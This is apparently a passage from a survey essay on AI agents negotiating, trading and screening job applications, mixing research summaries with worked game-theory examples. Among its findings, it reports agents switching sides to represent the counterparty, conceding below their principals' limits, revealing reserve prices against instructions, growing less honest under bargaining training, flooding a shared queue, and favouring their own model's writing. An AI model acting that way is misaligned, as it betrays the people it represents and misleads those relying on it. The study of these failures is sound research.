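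The final price followed the opening price closely. The correlation was 0.78 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 bargained with itself and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where 1 would mean that a higher opening price always went with a higher final price. Ríos and colleagues interpret this as *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first number mentioned.

These correlations probably overstate the effect, because the researchers first converted the opening and final prices into positions between the seller's cost and the buyer's limit. If every seller opened at 55 and every deal closed at 50, the opening offer could not explain any difference in final prices, but the converted figures would still rise and fall together as costs and limits varied. Some of the correlation may therefore come from a habit of choosing round numbers.

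*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that agents neglect what their principals want. In the study, agents negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery, colour and warranty. Each agent had private weights for how important each term was. The final price was only weakly related to either side's weight on price, but strongly related to the first price proposed.

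In some runs, agents received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. By the middle of the negotiation, more than 70% of the preferences they attributed to the other side were correct. But sellers with the list tended to give buyers what they wanted without asking for enough in return, whereas a skilled negotiator would trade small concessions for larger gains. On a scale where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is ideal, the buyer's average result rose from 0.65 to 0.72 when only the seller had the list. The seller's fell from 0.45 to 0.40, though that fall is small enough that it could be due to chance.

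Requiring agents to name something they wanted in return for each concession did not help. Among agents that knew each other's priorities, the share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals they reached were no more efficient.

More ambitious opening offers were also associated with higher earnings in Pan and colleagues' tests of newer models, with a typical correlation of 0.39. An agent that opens ambitiously may also bargain harder later, so the opening offer may not have caused the whole difference.

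### Fairness, strength or habit?

Habit explains these results better than fairness or strength does. Each row of Liang and Xu's table comes from models bargaining with copies of themselves, so neither side had the stronger model. The buyer's share ranged from 38% to 91%. It should have been near half everywhere if agents were aiming for a fair division, and similar across models if they were all playing the equilibrium well, because they all faced the same conditions. The differences between companies also persisted when agents could exchange only numbers, so persuasive language does not explain them.

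The agents tended towards an even split even when one side was much more patient and theory predicted a very uneven one. Whether that is fair depends on whether a patient party deserves more. Ríos and colleagues also found a pattern that is hard to call fair. Sellers took most of the surplus when it was small, and buyers took most of it when it was large. The advantage passed from seller to buyer at a surplus of about 50 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 65 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At the surplus of 40 in the opening example, both models would favour the seller.

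A stronger model has an advantage over a weaker one from the same company, as both Project Deal and the GPT-5.2 matches show. The pattern is less clear between companies. Liang and Xu argue that a model's bargaining style can outweigh its capability, but their matches between companies used only top models, so those matches do not show that a small model from one company can beat a large one from another.

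Bargainers can also get similar overall results while making different kinds of offers. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, had groups of three trade coloured chips that each player valued differently. In the medium version of the game, 2024-era GPT-4o agents captured 62% of the possible gains and humans captured 59%. Humans usually offered about as many chips as they asked for, while GPT-4o often offered more. Purpose-built Bayesian programs, which estimated the other players' values from their decisions, asked for more chips than they offered. Other players often rejected these proposals, but the programs still captured 74% to 80% of the possible gains.

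Each group contained only one kind of player, so nobody has measured how different kinds do against each other in this game. GPT-4o's generosity did little harm to its group's results because other GPT-4o agents received the extra chips. A GPT-4o agent that was as generous to a Bayesian program would probably lose heavily.

### Choosing among many offers

Competition should protect a buyer whose agent bargains badly, but only if the agent finds the alternatives and compares them properly. In the opening example, the option to buy elsewhere for 70 lowered the price from 60 to 55 under Nash's solution.

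*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, where customers' agents ordered from businesses' agents. In one version, 100 customers each wanted particular Mexican dishes and amenities such as parking, and 300 restaurants competed for their orders. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers when the search tool returned the three best matches, but the agents did worse with a more realistic search.

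Showing the customers' agents more restaurants made their choices worse still. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few restaurants, no matter how many they saw. They also tended to accept the first proposal they received, which gave response speed 10 to 30 times as much influence as quality. In such a market, a restaurant would gain more by answering quickly than by improving its food or lowering its prices.

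Sellers and platforms could learn to exploit biases like this without knowing they exist. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated a platform and six sellers that all used Q-learning. The platform decided how much sellers' payments affected the ranking, and which products got a badge or a decoy beside them. Sellers decided how much to pay for a better position and how manipulative to make their product descriptions. A formula stood in for the shopping agent and gave some weight to quality and price, but much more to a product's position in the list.

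Without badges, decoys or manipulative descriptions, the formula makes the agent about 3.5 times as likely to choose the worst product when it is in first place as the best product when it is in fourth. The best product is worth 0.41 more than it costs, while the worst is worth 0.12 less than it costs. The table shows how customers fared once the platform, the sellers or both began to learn.

| Who learns | Customers' average surplus | Change |
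|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.303 | – |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Both | 0.191 | −37.1% |

When the platform ranked products by quality, the sellers' manipulation helped customers. Better products earned their sellers more per sale and appeared near the top, where persuasive descriptions worked best, so manipulation steered the agent towards them. When the platform sold the top positions instead, manipulation also worked for bad products. The two separate effects add up to a predicted loss of 17.4%, less than half the loss when both learned.

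The size of this effect depends heavily on the formula. Affonso based the importance of position on tests in which Claude Sonnet 4 chose from the top half of a list 77% of the time. Those tests support a large effect of position, but the small weight on quality is an assumption. Tripling that weight roughly halved the extra harm from the platform and sellers learning together. The simulated platform earns only from sellers' payments and never loses customers, so it has no incentive to avoid showing customers bad products.

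"Collusion" describes this behaviour only loosely, because the sellers' prices do not change, nobody gives up an immediate gain for fear of retaliation, and Affonso notes that sellers' profits fall. Only the platform gains, at the expense of customers and sellers.

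## When does a conversation between agents produce an empty result?

Two agents can talk politely, agree on a deal and still reach a result that has little to do with what their principals want. This can happen when their interests conflict so much that neither has reason to believe the other. In most experiments so far, though, at least one agent could have done better.

### Talk that nobody has reason to believe

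Economists call talk *cheap* when it doesn't directly affect payoffs and the listener can't check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard theory, and *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives a simple example. A company wants to hire Sally for one of two jobs. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, while the company considers the two equally likely. It wants her in the demanding job only if her ability is high. In each cell of the table, the first number is Sally's payoff and the second is the company's.

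| Sally's ability | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| High | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Low | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Sally has no reason to lie here, because the wrong job is bad for her too. She states her ability and the company believes her.

Suppose the demanding job pays better, so that a low-ability Sally would get 2 from it instead of 0. She then claims high ability whether or not she has it, so the company learns nothing from her claim. It would earn 0.5 on average by giving her the demanding job and 1.5 by giving her the undemanding one, so it always gives her the undemanding one. Employers face the same problem with application letters once software can write a good one for anybody.

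Sally loses from babbling as well. If she always told the truth, she would earn 1.5 on average and the company 2. With babbling, she earns 0.5 and the company 1.5. But the company can't count on her honesty, since a low-ability Sally gets 2 by lying and only 1 by telling the truth.

A babbling equilibrium always exists, even in the first version of the example. In it, the speaker talks at random and the listener ignores the talk, and each is a best response to the other. Farrell and Rabin consider this outcome absurd when the two sides share a language and have no reason to deceive each other, because people start from the usual meaning of words and then ask whether the speaker has a motive to lie.

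Many conflicts of interest are only partial. Suppose a contractor's agent knows how large a repair a house needs, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every size equally likely. The owner wants exactly that repair, and the contractor wants one larger by *b*. Sobel and Crawford proved that the contractor can then credibly report only a range.

With *b* = 0.1, the most informative equilibrium has two messages, "small" for repairs below 0.3 and "large" for repairs above it. The owner orders a repair of 0.15 or 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. If the house needs exactly 0.3, the contractor would like to do 0.4, which is equally far from both orders. The contractor prefers the smaller order when the house needs less than 0.3 and the larger order when it needs more, so it never gains by lying. The number of ranges *N* must satisfy 2*bN*(*N* − 1) < 1, a condition that *When Is a Game a Markov Decision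 Process?* (2026) applies to learning agents. Up to seven ranges are possible when *b* is 0.01, and once *b* reaches 0.25, babbling is the only equilibrium.

A longer conversation does not solve the problem. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) studies a model in which every type of sender wants the receiver to cooperate as much as possible. It proves that if messages are free to send, the receiver learns nothing, however many rounds the two sides exchange. Buyers' agents that all claim a limit of $55 are much like these senders.

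### Would a better agent avoid it?

An empty result is a malfunction that a better agent would avoid if one agent could have done better for its principal by acting differently while the others behaved the same. If no agent could have done so, the result is an equilibrium, and more capable agents will reach it too unless somebody changes the incentives.

One equilibrium can still be worse for everyone than another. When Sally and the company have the same interests but babble anyway, neither can do better by changing alone, although both would gain if they started talking and listening together. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* points out that a suitable cost for sending messages can make an informative equilibrium the only one.

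### Language models reveal too much to babble

So far, language models have mostly revealed more than theory predicts, rather than babbling. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, put eight models in the contractor's position, with values of *b* up to 0.12, and collected 39,569 messages. The models usually stated the true number plus their own bias, where theory predicts vague ranges. If the truth was 0.50 and *b* was 0.12, the typical message was 0.62, and a receiver that knew the bias could subtract it to recover the truth exactly.

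When *b* was 0.12, the models' messages scored about 0.82 on a scale from 0 (babbling) to 1 (full revelation), compared with 0.18 for the most informative equilibrium. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. The receiver was a statistical procedure fitted to each model's messages, so another language model might not decode them as well.

By the test, this openness is also a malfunction, although it helps the listener. A sender whose listener always subtracts 0.12 should add 0.24. Listeners would then have to subtract more, and the numbers would gradually lose their meaning. The models' messages stay informative only because the models don't exploit the listener's trust.

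Training could change that. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) trained a small model to maximise its own gain in bargaining, without rewarding deception as such. The model became better at bargaining and less honest. Training both sides together led to a one-sided equilibrium that destroyed much of the value of trading.

Learning from rewards doesn't always end in babbling, however. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) studied a Q-learning sender whose listener always responds optimally to the sender's current strategy. When their interests agreed, the sender learned to communicate even if its first messages were random, and any stable outcome kept at least 98% of the possible gain in the main version of the model. When their interests conflicted, no outcome was stable. The sender kept inflating its messages and the listener kept adjusting, but in simulations the changing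 messages were informative enough that both did better than in the best equilibrium.

### Agents that switch sides

Language-model agents sometimes stop representing their principal partway through a conversation and start to sound like the other side. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) describes a hotel booking in which the customer's agent began to talk like the hotel and proposed a package. The hotel's agent did not react to the change and accepted the package.

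The Salesforce researchers ran more than 2,500 conversations in 66 configurations. Most were between a customer's agent and a seller's agent, about hotel rooms, cars or industrial supplies. GPT-4o then read the conversations and judged whether either agent had abandoned its role. Its verdicts matched those of human reviewers 91% of the time in a sample of 150.

Echoing rates ranged from 5% to 70% depending on the model and the type of deal, and customers' agents echoed more often than sellers' agents. Models that reasoned before replying echoed in 32.8% of conversations, compared with 37.7% for those that didn't. More reasoning effort made no difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash still echoed in 64% to 73% of conversations even when its instructions said it represented only the customer and was not responsible for the hotel's revenue. A small Llama model with 8 billion parameters echoed in only 11.5%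 of conversations, so size does not explain the differences.

The problem began at turn 7.6 on average and grew as conversations went on. An attempted fix, reminding agents of their role every few turns, made the conversations disorderly.

Echoing is a clear malfunction, because an agent that kept asking for what its customer wanted would do better against the same seller. The researchers looked for echoing only in the 93% of conversations that ended in a transaction, so a firm that counted only completed transactions would miss it. But their rates count lapses from the assigned role and don't measure how much the customers lost.

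Requiring each reply to state the agent's role in a separate field cut echoing to 9%. The test covered GPT and Claude Sonnet models but not Gemini, which could not combine the format with the tools the agents needed. Because Gemini echoed most, comparing the 9% with the overall averages, which include it, exaggerates the improvement.

### Polite loops and deadlocks

Agents can also stay in their roles and still produce no result. *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (Nakatsu and Wang, 2026) studied *polite loops*, in which agents keep rewording an approach that has already failed. A team of Gemini 2.5 Pro agents tried to get a sales meeting with a simulated executive at a cryptocurrency fund. A language model wrote the executive's replies, but fixed rules decided whether the executive agreed. To succeed, a message had to mention the pressure on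 the fund's analysts and present the product as extra capacity for them.

The study is small, with five runs of each of six versions. Agents using ordinary sales tactics sent 20 messages over five runs, and none met the condition. In another ten runs, the teams also had written business rules and an agent that set the strategy. Three of these runs succeeded, each with the first message, and no team succeeded after its first message failed. The loop is a malfunction, because a different message would have secured the meeting.

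In the other 15 runs, the executive demanded that the agents open a link to a confidentiality agreement, which their instructions forbade. The software treated this as a deadlock before the agents had replied. In five runs, the agents had no recovery procedure and never got the meeting. In another five, software erased the agents' record of the conversation and sent a prewritten message, and the agents got the meeting every time. In the last five, a language model drafted the recovery message. A reviewing model approved four of the drafts, but all five failed an automatic check. The software sent the prewritten message instead, and the agents got the meeting in all five runs.

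The contrast between none and all is less informative than it looks. Runs without a recovery procedure stopped as soon as the software detected the deadlock, so the agents had no chance to resolve it themselves. The researchers also knew the executive's rules and wrote the message to satisfy them. Erasing the agents' record could not have affected the result, because the message was always the same and the run ended right after it.

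This deadlock counts as a malfunction only because an acceptable message existed. If the executive had truly refused to meet without a signature, the agents would have been right to end the conversation, just as some negotiations fail without either agent making a mistake.

### Does training for agreeableness explain early concession?

Developers train language models partly on human ratings, and people tend to prefer agreeable answers. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) suggest in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* that this may be why agents concede too early, but they did not test the idea.

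Their own experiment shows how hard it is to identify the cause. Two agents divided 100 units each of two goods. One valued the first good at 2 per unit and the second at 1, and the other valued them the other way round. If they split both goods evenly, each gets 150. If each takes all of the good it values more, each gets 200. When two small Llama models bargained freely and reached a deal, they captured about 75% of the best total on average, which is what an even split would give. An agent might propose an even split because it is agreeable or because it never looked for a better trade.

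Some concessions seem to happen because the agent fails to check its principal's limit. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) had groups of five agents negotiate over projects, each with a minimum score that a deal had to reach. When GPT-5.4-Mini did not reason first, 67.8% of its agreements fell below at least one party's minimum. With reasoning, the share was 14.7%. For Grok 4.1 Fast, it fell from 45.9% to zero. Such large drops suggest that many of the bad deals were oversights, though reasoning may also help an agreeable agent resist pressure. Echoing hardly changed with reasoning, so it probably has a different cause.

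Cosentino and colleagues found that sellers were more accommodating than buyers, even though the same model played both roles. A general tendency to please should affect both roles equally, so it probably doesn't explain the difference by itself. One possible reason for the difference is that selling resembles the customer service that developers train models to provide. Accommodation also varies by model. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), several models playing the seller revealed their lowest acceptable price early, against their instructions, while GPT-4o-mini held its position slightly more firmly than human negotiators did.

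Agents can learn to concede less. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) used negotiation results to further train a small model that often gave up too much after meeting resistance. As a buyer, the trained model opened with a lower price and raised its offers more slowly. In deals with several terms, it gave way mainly on the ones that mattered least to it. Early concession is therefore a malfunction that training can reduce, but the result doesn't show whether the cause was a lack of bargaining practice or excessive agreeableness. A direct test would compare the same model before and after it was trained on human ratings.

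### When every agent makes the same choice

Agents that run the same model can produce an empty result even when each one understands its task, because they tend to make the same choices. In a writing workshop that Anthropic set up, several Claude agents titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. When each agent in a group could build anything impressive, more than half built one of two kinds of program. Those working on similar projects ran into the same problems, even though they could talk to each other.

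The agents in Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma could also communicate, but they all defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their total reward. Once everyone defects, an agent that cooperates alone loses more, so mutual defection can persist as an equilibrium. Cooperation can also be an equilibrium, under the same conditions that let patient sellers keep prices high. The agents were identical, and a more varied group might have kept some cooperators for the others to rejoin.

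In another experiment, agents submitted jobs to a computer system with limited capacity. They had no other way to coordinate, so they wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests. With so many requests, whether a job is accepted probably depends more on luck than on its importance.

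An agent that sent fewer requests would not necessarily have done better. Suppose ten agents send 240,000 requests each, and the system picks 117 at random. Each agent gets about 12 jobs. If one agent cuts its requests to 24,000 and the others don't, it gets about one. Flooding the queue can therefore be an equilibrium, and a more capable agent might do it too.

Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on rules, but notes that its success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how cooperative the model is. The model's developer could also change the model itself, which would affect every copy at once. Agents in real use will have different instructions and histories, and often different models, so Anthropic expects them to behave less uniformly than in these experiments.

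### Groups that miss the decisive facts

Anthropic also tested whether groups of agents could combine what they knew. Four agents discussed two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then voted. The facts all four knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also knew something the others didn't.

Suppose all four agents know the same two good things about candidate A, and each knows a different good thing about candidate B. Every agent starts by preferring A, two points to one. If they pool their facts, B wins four to two.

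In 400 trials per model, groups running Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups running the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, worse than chance, because the shared facts favored the worse option. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the difficulty was in the discussion.

The agents all wanted the same thing, so a conflict of interest cannot explain the failure. They were in Sally's position in the first version of the example, where honest talk is an equilibrium and everyone gains from it. The failure looks like a malfunction, and Mythos 5's result suggests that a better model can avoid most of it. Agents need not be identical to fail this way, since human groups also tend to discuss what everyone already knows. Members with other information keep it to themselves or drop it once a consensus forms.

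Teaching agents to believe anyone who brings new facts would make them vulnerable to liars. In another Anthropic experiment, an agent made decisions such as choosing a route, using reports from four scouts. One scout sometimes lied, and the agent could detect this only from contradictions between the reports. When the lies were most frequent, Sonnet models chose correctly about 62% of the time, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. A good agent has to learn to ignore the lone dissenter in this experiment, even though it should listen to the one in the hiring discussion.

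## What can screening still reveal when applicants and employers both use AI?

A job application reveals ability only if strong applicants find it easier to produce than weak ones do. Language models have narrowed that difference for written applications, and employers on one large freelancing platform now give tailored letters much less weight than they used to. Employers can still learn from work records and supervised tests, but records disadvantage newcomers and tests cost money.

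### A letter that only strong workers write

Michael Spence's 1973 model shows how a letter can be informative even if nothing in it is useful to the employer. Suppose half of workers are strong and worth 100 to an employer, and the other half are weak and worth 60. Employers compete for workers, so they pay what they expect a worker to be worth. Writing a good cover letter takes time and effort worth 10 to a strong worker and 50 to a weak worker.

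If employers pay 100 to anyone with a good letter and 60 to everyone else, a strong worker who writes a good letter keeps 90, but a weak worker who writes one keeps only 50, less than the 60 they would get without it. So only strong workers write good letters, and employers are right to pay more for them. This is a *separating equilibrium*, the opposite of a pooling one.

Suppose AI cuts the cost of a good letter to 1 for everyone. At the old pay rates, a weak worker who wrote one would keep 99, so all weak workers write one. Letter writers are then worth 80 on average, and employers pay them 80. The letter reveals nothing, but workers still have to write one as long as employers take a missing letter as a sign of weakness. Employers could also stop asking for letters, and *AI killed the cover letter* (Gioino, 2026) reports a Wharton economist's view that the practice won't last much longer.

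The table shows what workers keep after paying for the letter.

| | Strong worker | Weak worker | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI, only strong workers write | 90 | 60 | 75 |
| With AI, everyone writes | 79 | 79 | 79 |
| Nobody writes | 80 | 80 | 80 |

AI leaves each strong worker 11 worse off and each weak worker 19 better off. Employers break even in every case. Workers are better off on average, because the old letters took effort to write and only affected who got paid more.

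Losing the signal does more damage when employers use it to decide who does which job. Suppose there is also a simpler job in which anyone produces 75. With informative letters, weak workers take the simpler job, and average output is 87.5. Without informative letters, employers put everyone in the demanding job, and average output falls by 7.5 to 80. Cheaper letters save 4 per worker, leaving a net loss of 3.5.

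The signal depends on the letter costing weak workers more than strong ones. In the first version, employers pay 40 more for a worker they believe is strong, so the letter distinguishes the two groups as long as it costs strong workers less than 40 and weak workers more than 40, whether or not they use AI to write it.

### What changed on Freelancer.com

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) looks for this kind of signal on Freelancer.com, where workers apply for one-off jobs with a price and a short written proposal. The data cover about 2.7 million applications for 61,000 coding jobs between 2021 and mid-2024. In Tuck School of Business's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin says that employers on the site receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, so anything they can learn beyond the price is valuable.

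To measure tailoring, the researchers had a language model grade proposals from 0 to 2 on nine questions. Five were about how well the proposal fitted the job, such as whether the worker had read the details and understood the goal. The other four were about general qualities such as clear English and relevant experience. The five questions about fit counted double, and a proposal almost identical to another by the same worker got zero on them. In a small check, the model's grades matched a person's at least as closely as two people's grades matched each other.

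Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the price by about $26, when the average price was $149. Workers spent only about a minute and a half on each application. Those who spent longer wrote more tailored proposals and, once hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

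By spring 2024, one standard deviation in score was worth about $15. Scores had also become more spread out, so a standard deviation covered more points than before, and the effect of each point on a worker's chances had fallen by almost two thirds. By these estimates, the signal kept between a third and three fifths of its value, although Galdin and Silbert describe it as having collapsed. But a higher score no longer predicted a five-star rating, and proposals written with the platform's AI tool scored more than twice the old average. The time a worker had spent on the application still predicted a five-star rating, but employers can't see that time.

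The wider spread of scores also means that the proposals did not all become alike, despite the LinkedIn chief executive's remark about similar-looking applicants. Employers could still tell a tailored proposal from a generic one, but the difference was less informative.

Galdin and Silbert also fitted a model of the market to the data from before ChatGPT, then simulated what would happen if proposals revealed nothing. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Nobody has observed this change, and the simulation removes the signal completely, whereas real employers still placed some value on tailoring in 2024. It also keeps everything else as it was before language models.

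Strong workers lose in the simulation partly because their costs tend to be higher, so they can't win jobs by charging less. Average wages fall by 5%. Employers hire weaker workers but also pay less, and end up slightly better off. The market as a whole loses only 1%, so most of the effect is a transfer between people, as in Spence's model.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, measured how hiring for programming and marketing jobs changed on the same platform after it introduced its AI writing tool in April 2023. They measured tailoring by how closely the keywords in a letter matched those in the job post. The correlation between tailoring and getting a callback from the employer fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers could not see who had used it.

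Employers relied more on reputation. The correlation between callbacks and the platform's score for past work rose by 22%. Reputation may be a poor substitute for a letter, since Galdin and Silbert estimate that it and the other characteristics employers can observe explain only about 3% of the variation in ability. Relying on reputation also makes it harder for newcomers to get a first job.

Cui and colleagues found no evidence that overall hiring, job completion or wages changed in the five months after the tool's launch. This is consistent with the simulation, because employers can hire the same number of people but choose different ones. Steady completion rates are harder to reconcile with a large shift towards weak workers, although AI may also have helped those workers finish their jobs.

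Effort still seems to help applicants who use AI. Most workers sent the tool's draft with little or no editing. When the same worker spent one standard deviation longer on editing, the chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, which is about two thirds of the average offer rate for AI-assisted applications. Workers may have spent more time on jobs that suited them, so editing may not explain the whole difference.

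### When AI makes ability easier to see

AI can also make a signal more informative if it helps experts more than novices. Suppose experts' letters score 70 out of 100 without AI and novices' letters score 50. If AI adds 20 points for experts and 5 for novices, the gap grows from 20 points to 35, and employers can tell the two groups apart more easily. If those gains were reversed, the gap would shrink to 5 points.

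*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) reports experiments run in 2023 to see which of these happens. In them, 343 people wrote job applications or startup pitches, first without ChatGPT and then with it. Each person wrote for a field they had worked in and for one they hadn't. About 800 people with hiring or investing experience then judged whether each writer had experience in the field. The researchers knew which writers did, so they could measure the judges' errors.

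When writers could use ChatGPT, evaluators' errors were 4% to 9% larger, and evaluators' demand for costlier evidence, such as a background check, rose by 6% to 9%. This loss is small compared with Spence's example, where the letter becomes worthless. But evaluators became more accurate when judging writers from non-English-speaking countries. ChatGPT helped experts in this group more than novices, possibly because experts knew the English terms used in their field and could guide the model better.

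The evaluators in this experiment knew which texts people had written with ChatGPT, but employers usually don't. In *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues had 137 students in the Netherlands each write a letter to one of four multinational firms. The firms' recruiters graded the letters without knowing who had used ChatGPT. Letters written with ChatGPT were better on average, and weaker applicants gained the most, but recruiters were no more likely to want to interview the students who had used it.

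ChatGPT mainly improved the introductions and conclusions, while recruiters cared about motivation and clarity. It removed 39% of grammatical errors but also used longer words, so the letters did not seem clearer. The students used GPT-3.5, and a current model may write about motivation more convincingly.

In a second experiment, 401 recruiters did no better than chance at spotting which letters involved AI. When the researchers told them which ones did, the recruiters rated the best letters written without AI more highly. Abbas Nejad and colleagues estimate that AI-written letters reduce the efficiency of hiring by up to 0.8%, because employers give every letter less weight.

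An older kind of writing aid had better results. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (2023) found that correcting jobseekers' résumés led to more hires and higher wages, and that employers were at least as satisfied with the people they hired. Only a fifth of the jobseekers came from English-speaking countries, so better English may have let employers see ability that language mistakes had hidden. That would fit Cowgill and colleagues' result for similar writers.

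### Screeners that favour certain models' writing

AI has also increased the number of applications employers must read. In Galdin and Silbert's data, the average coding job attracted 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards. If an employer uses a language model to sort them, the model may rank some applications higher because of how another model, or the same one, phrased them.

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) started with 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models became common. Several models wrote a new summary for each résumé, based on the rest of its contents. Each model then chose between its own summary and the résumé's original one.

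After adjustment for length, tone and other features of the writing, the five larger models were 67 to 82 percentage points more likely to choose their own summary than the human-written one. GPT-4o had the largest gap and would choose its own summary about 91% of the time and the human-written one 9% of the time. The three models compared with human judges also tended to choose their own summaries when the judges preferred the human-written ones.

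Results were mixed when two models competed. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over GPT-4o's, but GPT-4o also favoured DeepSeek-V3's. When the researchers used human judgements to account for quality, none of these preferences was statistically significant.

Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations, with four of ten résumés selected for interviews. Résumés with a summary written by the screener's own model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than those with a human-written summary.

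These percentages make the preference look stronger than it may be. The screener had to choose between two descriptions of the same person and couldn't call them equal. If it rated its own summary a hundredth of a point higher every time, it would choose that summary every time. In a real applicant pool, differences between candidates would often outweigh such a small preference.

*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) measures the strength of this preference using scores from 1 to 10. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of 10 jobs, and nine of those models scored the applications. When the evaluators saw only the letter, the most favoured writer, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 0.45 points above average, and the least favoured, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 0.53 below. When they also saw the CV, the top writer's advantage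 fell to 0.12. By comparison, on CVs alone, candidates who fitted the job well scored 2.25 points higher than those who fitted it moderately.

Some evaluators also favoured their own letters. With the CV included, DeepSeek V4 Flash rated its own letters 0.22 points higher than average, while Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no such preference.

Small differences can still matter near the cut-off. For each job, Pagan and colleagues counted how many of the 25 candidates in the stronger half would lose their place once evaluators considered letters as well as CVs. About two lost their place even when everyone used the same model. In the worst combination, where the stronger candidates used Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2, almost two more did.

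The preference seems to come from writing style. Evaluators rewarded a close match to the job advertisement far more than anything else, but they also rewarded readability. Measurable features of the text explained the preference almost as well as knowing which model wrote the letter, so evaluators do not seem to be responding to a hidden signature.

Pagan and colleagues worry that this harms poorer applicants, because the two lowest-ranked models were small enough to run for free on a laptop. But several companies offer free access to larger models, so an applicant without a subscription does not have to use one of these small models.

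An employer can reduce an AI screener's self-preference but may lose useful information by doing so. Telling GPT-4o to ignore whether AI had written a summary cut its self-preference from 82% to 61%. Adding two very small models and taking a majority vote cut it from 82% to 30%. Replacing the small models with coin tosses would have halved self-preference to 41%, but it would also have halved the screener's preference for better candidates. The drop to 30% therefore does not show that the panel chooses better candidates.

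### When applicants follow the screener

Applicants can respond to a screener's preferences, and their responses could feed on each other:

1. Some applicants learn that one model's letters get better results and switch to it, which costs them little.
2. Everyone else drops in the ranking as more of their competitors gain the advantage.
3. They switch too, and the letters converge on one style.

Xu and colleagues call this "lock-in". While people are still switching, the ranking depends partly on who has heard about the favoured tool. Once everyone uses it, it gives nobody an advantage and the letters are back in a pooling equilibrium. Employers can still learn from the CV, but the letter adds mostly noise, like the noise that made two candidates lose their places in Pagan and colleagues' tests when everyone used the same model.

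No study has observed applicants doing this. They may find it hard to know which model to choose, because the ratings change. GPT-4o-mini's letters were rated almost the highest when evaluators saw only the letters, but slightly below average when evaluators also saw the CV. An employer that replaces its screener could also change which letters do best.

Convergence would be easier if many employers used the same screener, since applicants would have only one screener to adapt to. A shared screener can cause problems even if applicants don't adapt. In 2021 the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that employers can make worse hires overall when they all use the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than each employer's own judgement.

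In a small example, two employers each hire one person from the same ten applicants, only one of whom is strong, and a coin toss decides who chooses first. An employer's own reviewer ranks the strong applicant first 50% of the time, while a screener shared by both employers does so 70% of the time. Otherwise, the reviewer or screener puts the strong applicant in one of the nine lower places at random.

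If both employers use their own reviewers, one of them hires the strong applicant 75% of the time, because the second reviewer often catches the first one's mistake. If both use the shared screener, this falls to 73%, because any mistake in the screener's ranking affects both employers. Yet each employer is better off using the screener whatever the other does. Switching from its reviewer to the screener raises its own chance of hiring the strong applicant from 38% to 53% if the other keeps its reviewer, and from 33% to 37% if the other uses the screener.

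The strong applicant also gets no second opinion. All five employers would fail to rank this applicant first about 3% of the time if they reviewed the application independently, but 30% of the time with the shared screener.

### Records, tests and interviews

Employers on Freelancer.com turned to work histories when letters became less informative, and theory supports this up to a point. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (Qian and Yu, 2026) models an employer that sees an applicant's record but has to infer other qualities from material the applicant can exaggerate, such as a letter or a take-home assignment. Some applicants can exaggerate more easily than others, and this skill is unrelated to the job.

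Suppose the job is worth 1 to each applicant, and exaggerating one's quality by *e* costs (*e*/θ)², where θ is the applicant's skill at exaggerating. No applicant will exaggerate by more than θ, since that would cost more than the job is worth. Among applicants with the same record, strong ones have a hidden quality of 3 and weak ones have 1, and θ is spread evenly from 0 to 10 in both groups.

A weak applicant can then claim a quality of 11 at most. If the employer sets the bar just above 11, only strong applicants with a θ above 8 will reach it, which is 20% of them. If AI widens the range of θ to between 0 and 100, the bar has to rise to just above 101, and only 2% of strong applicants reach it. Those who do spend at least 96% of what the job is worth to them.

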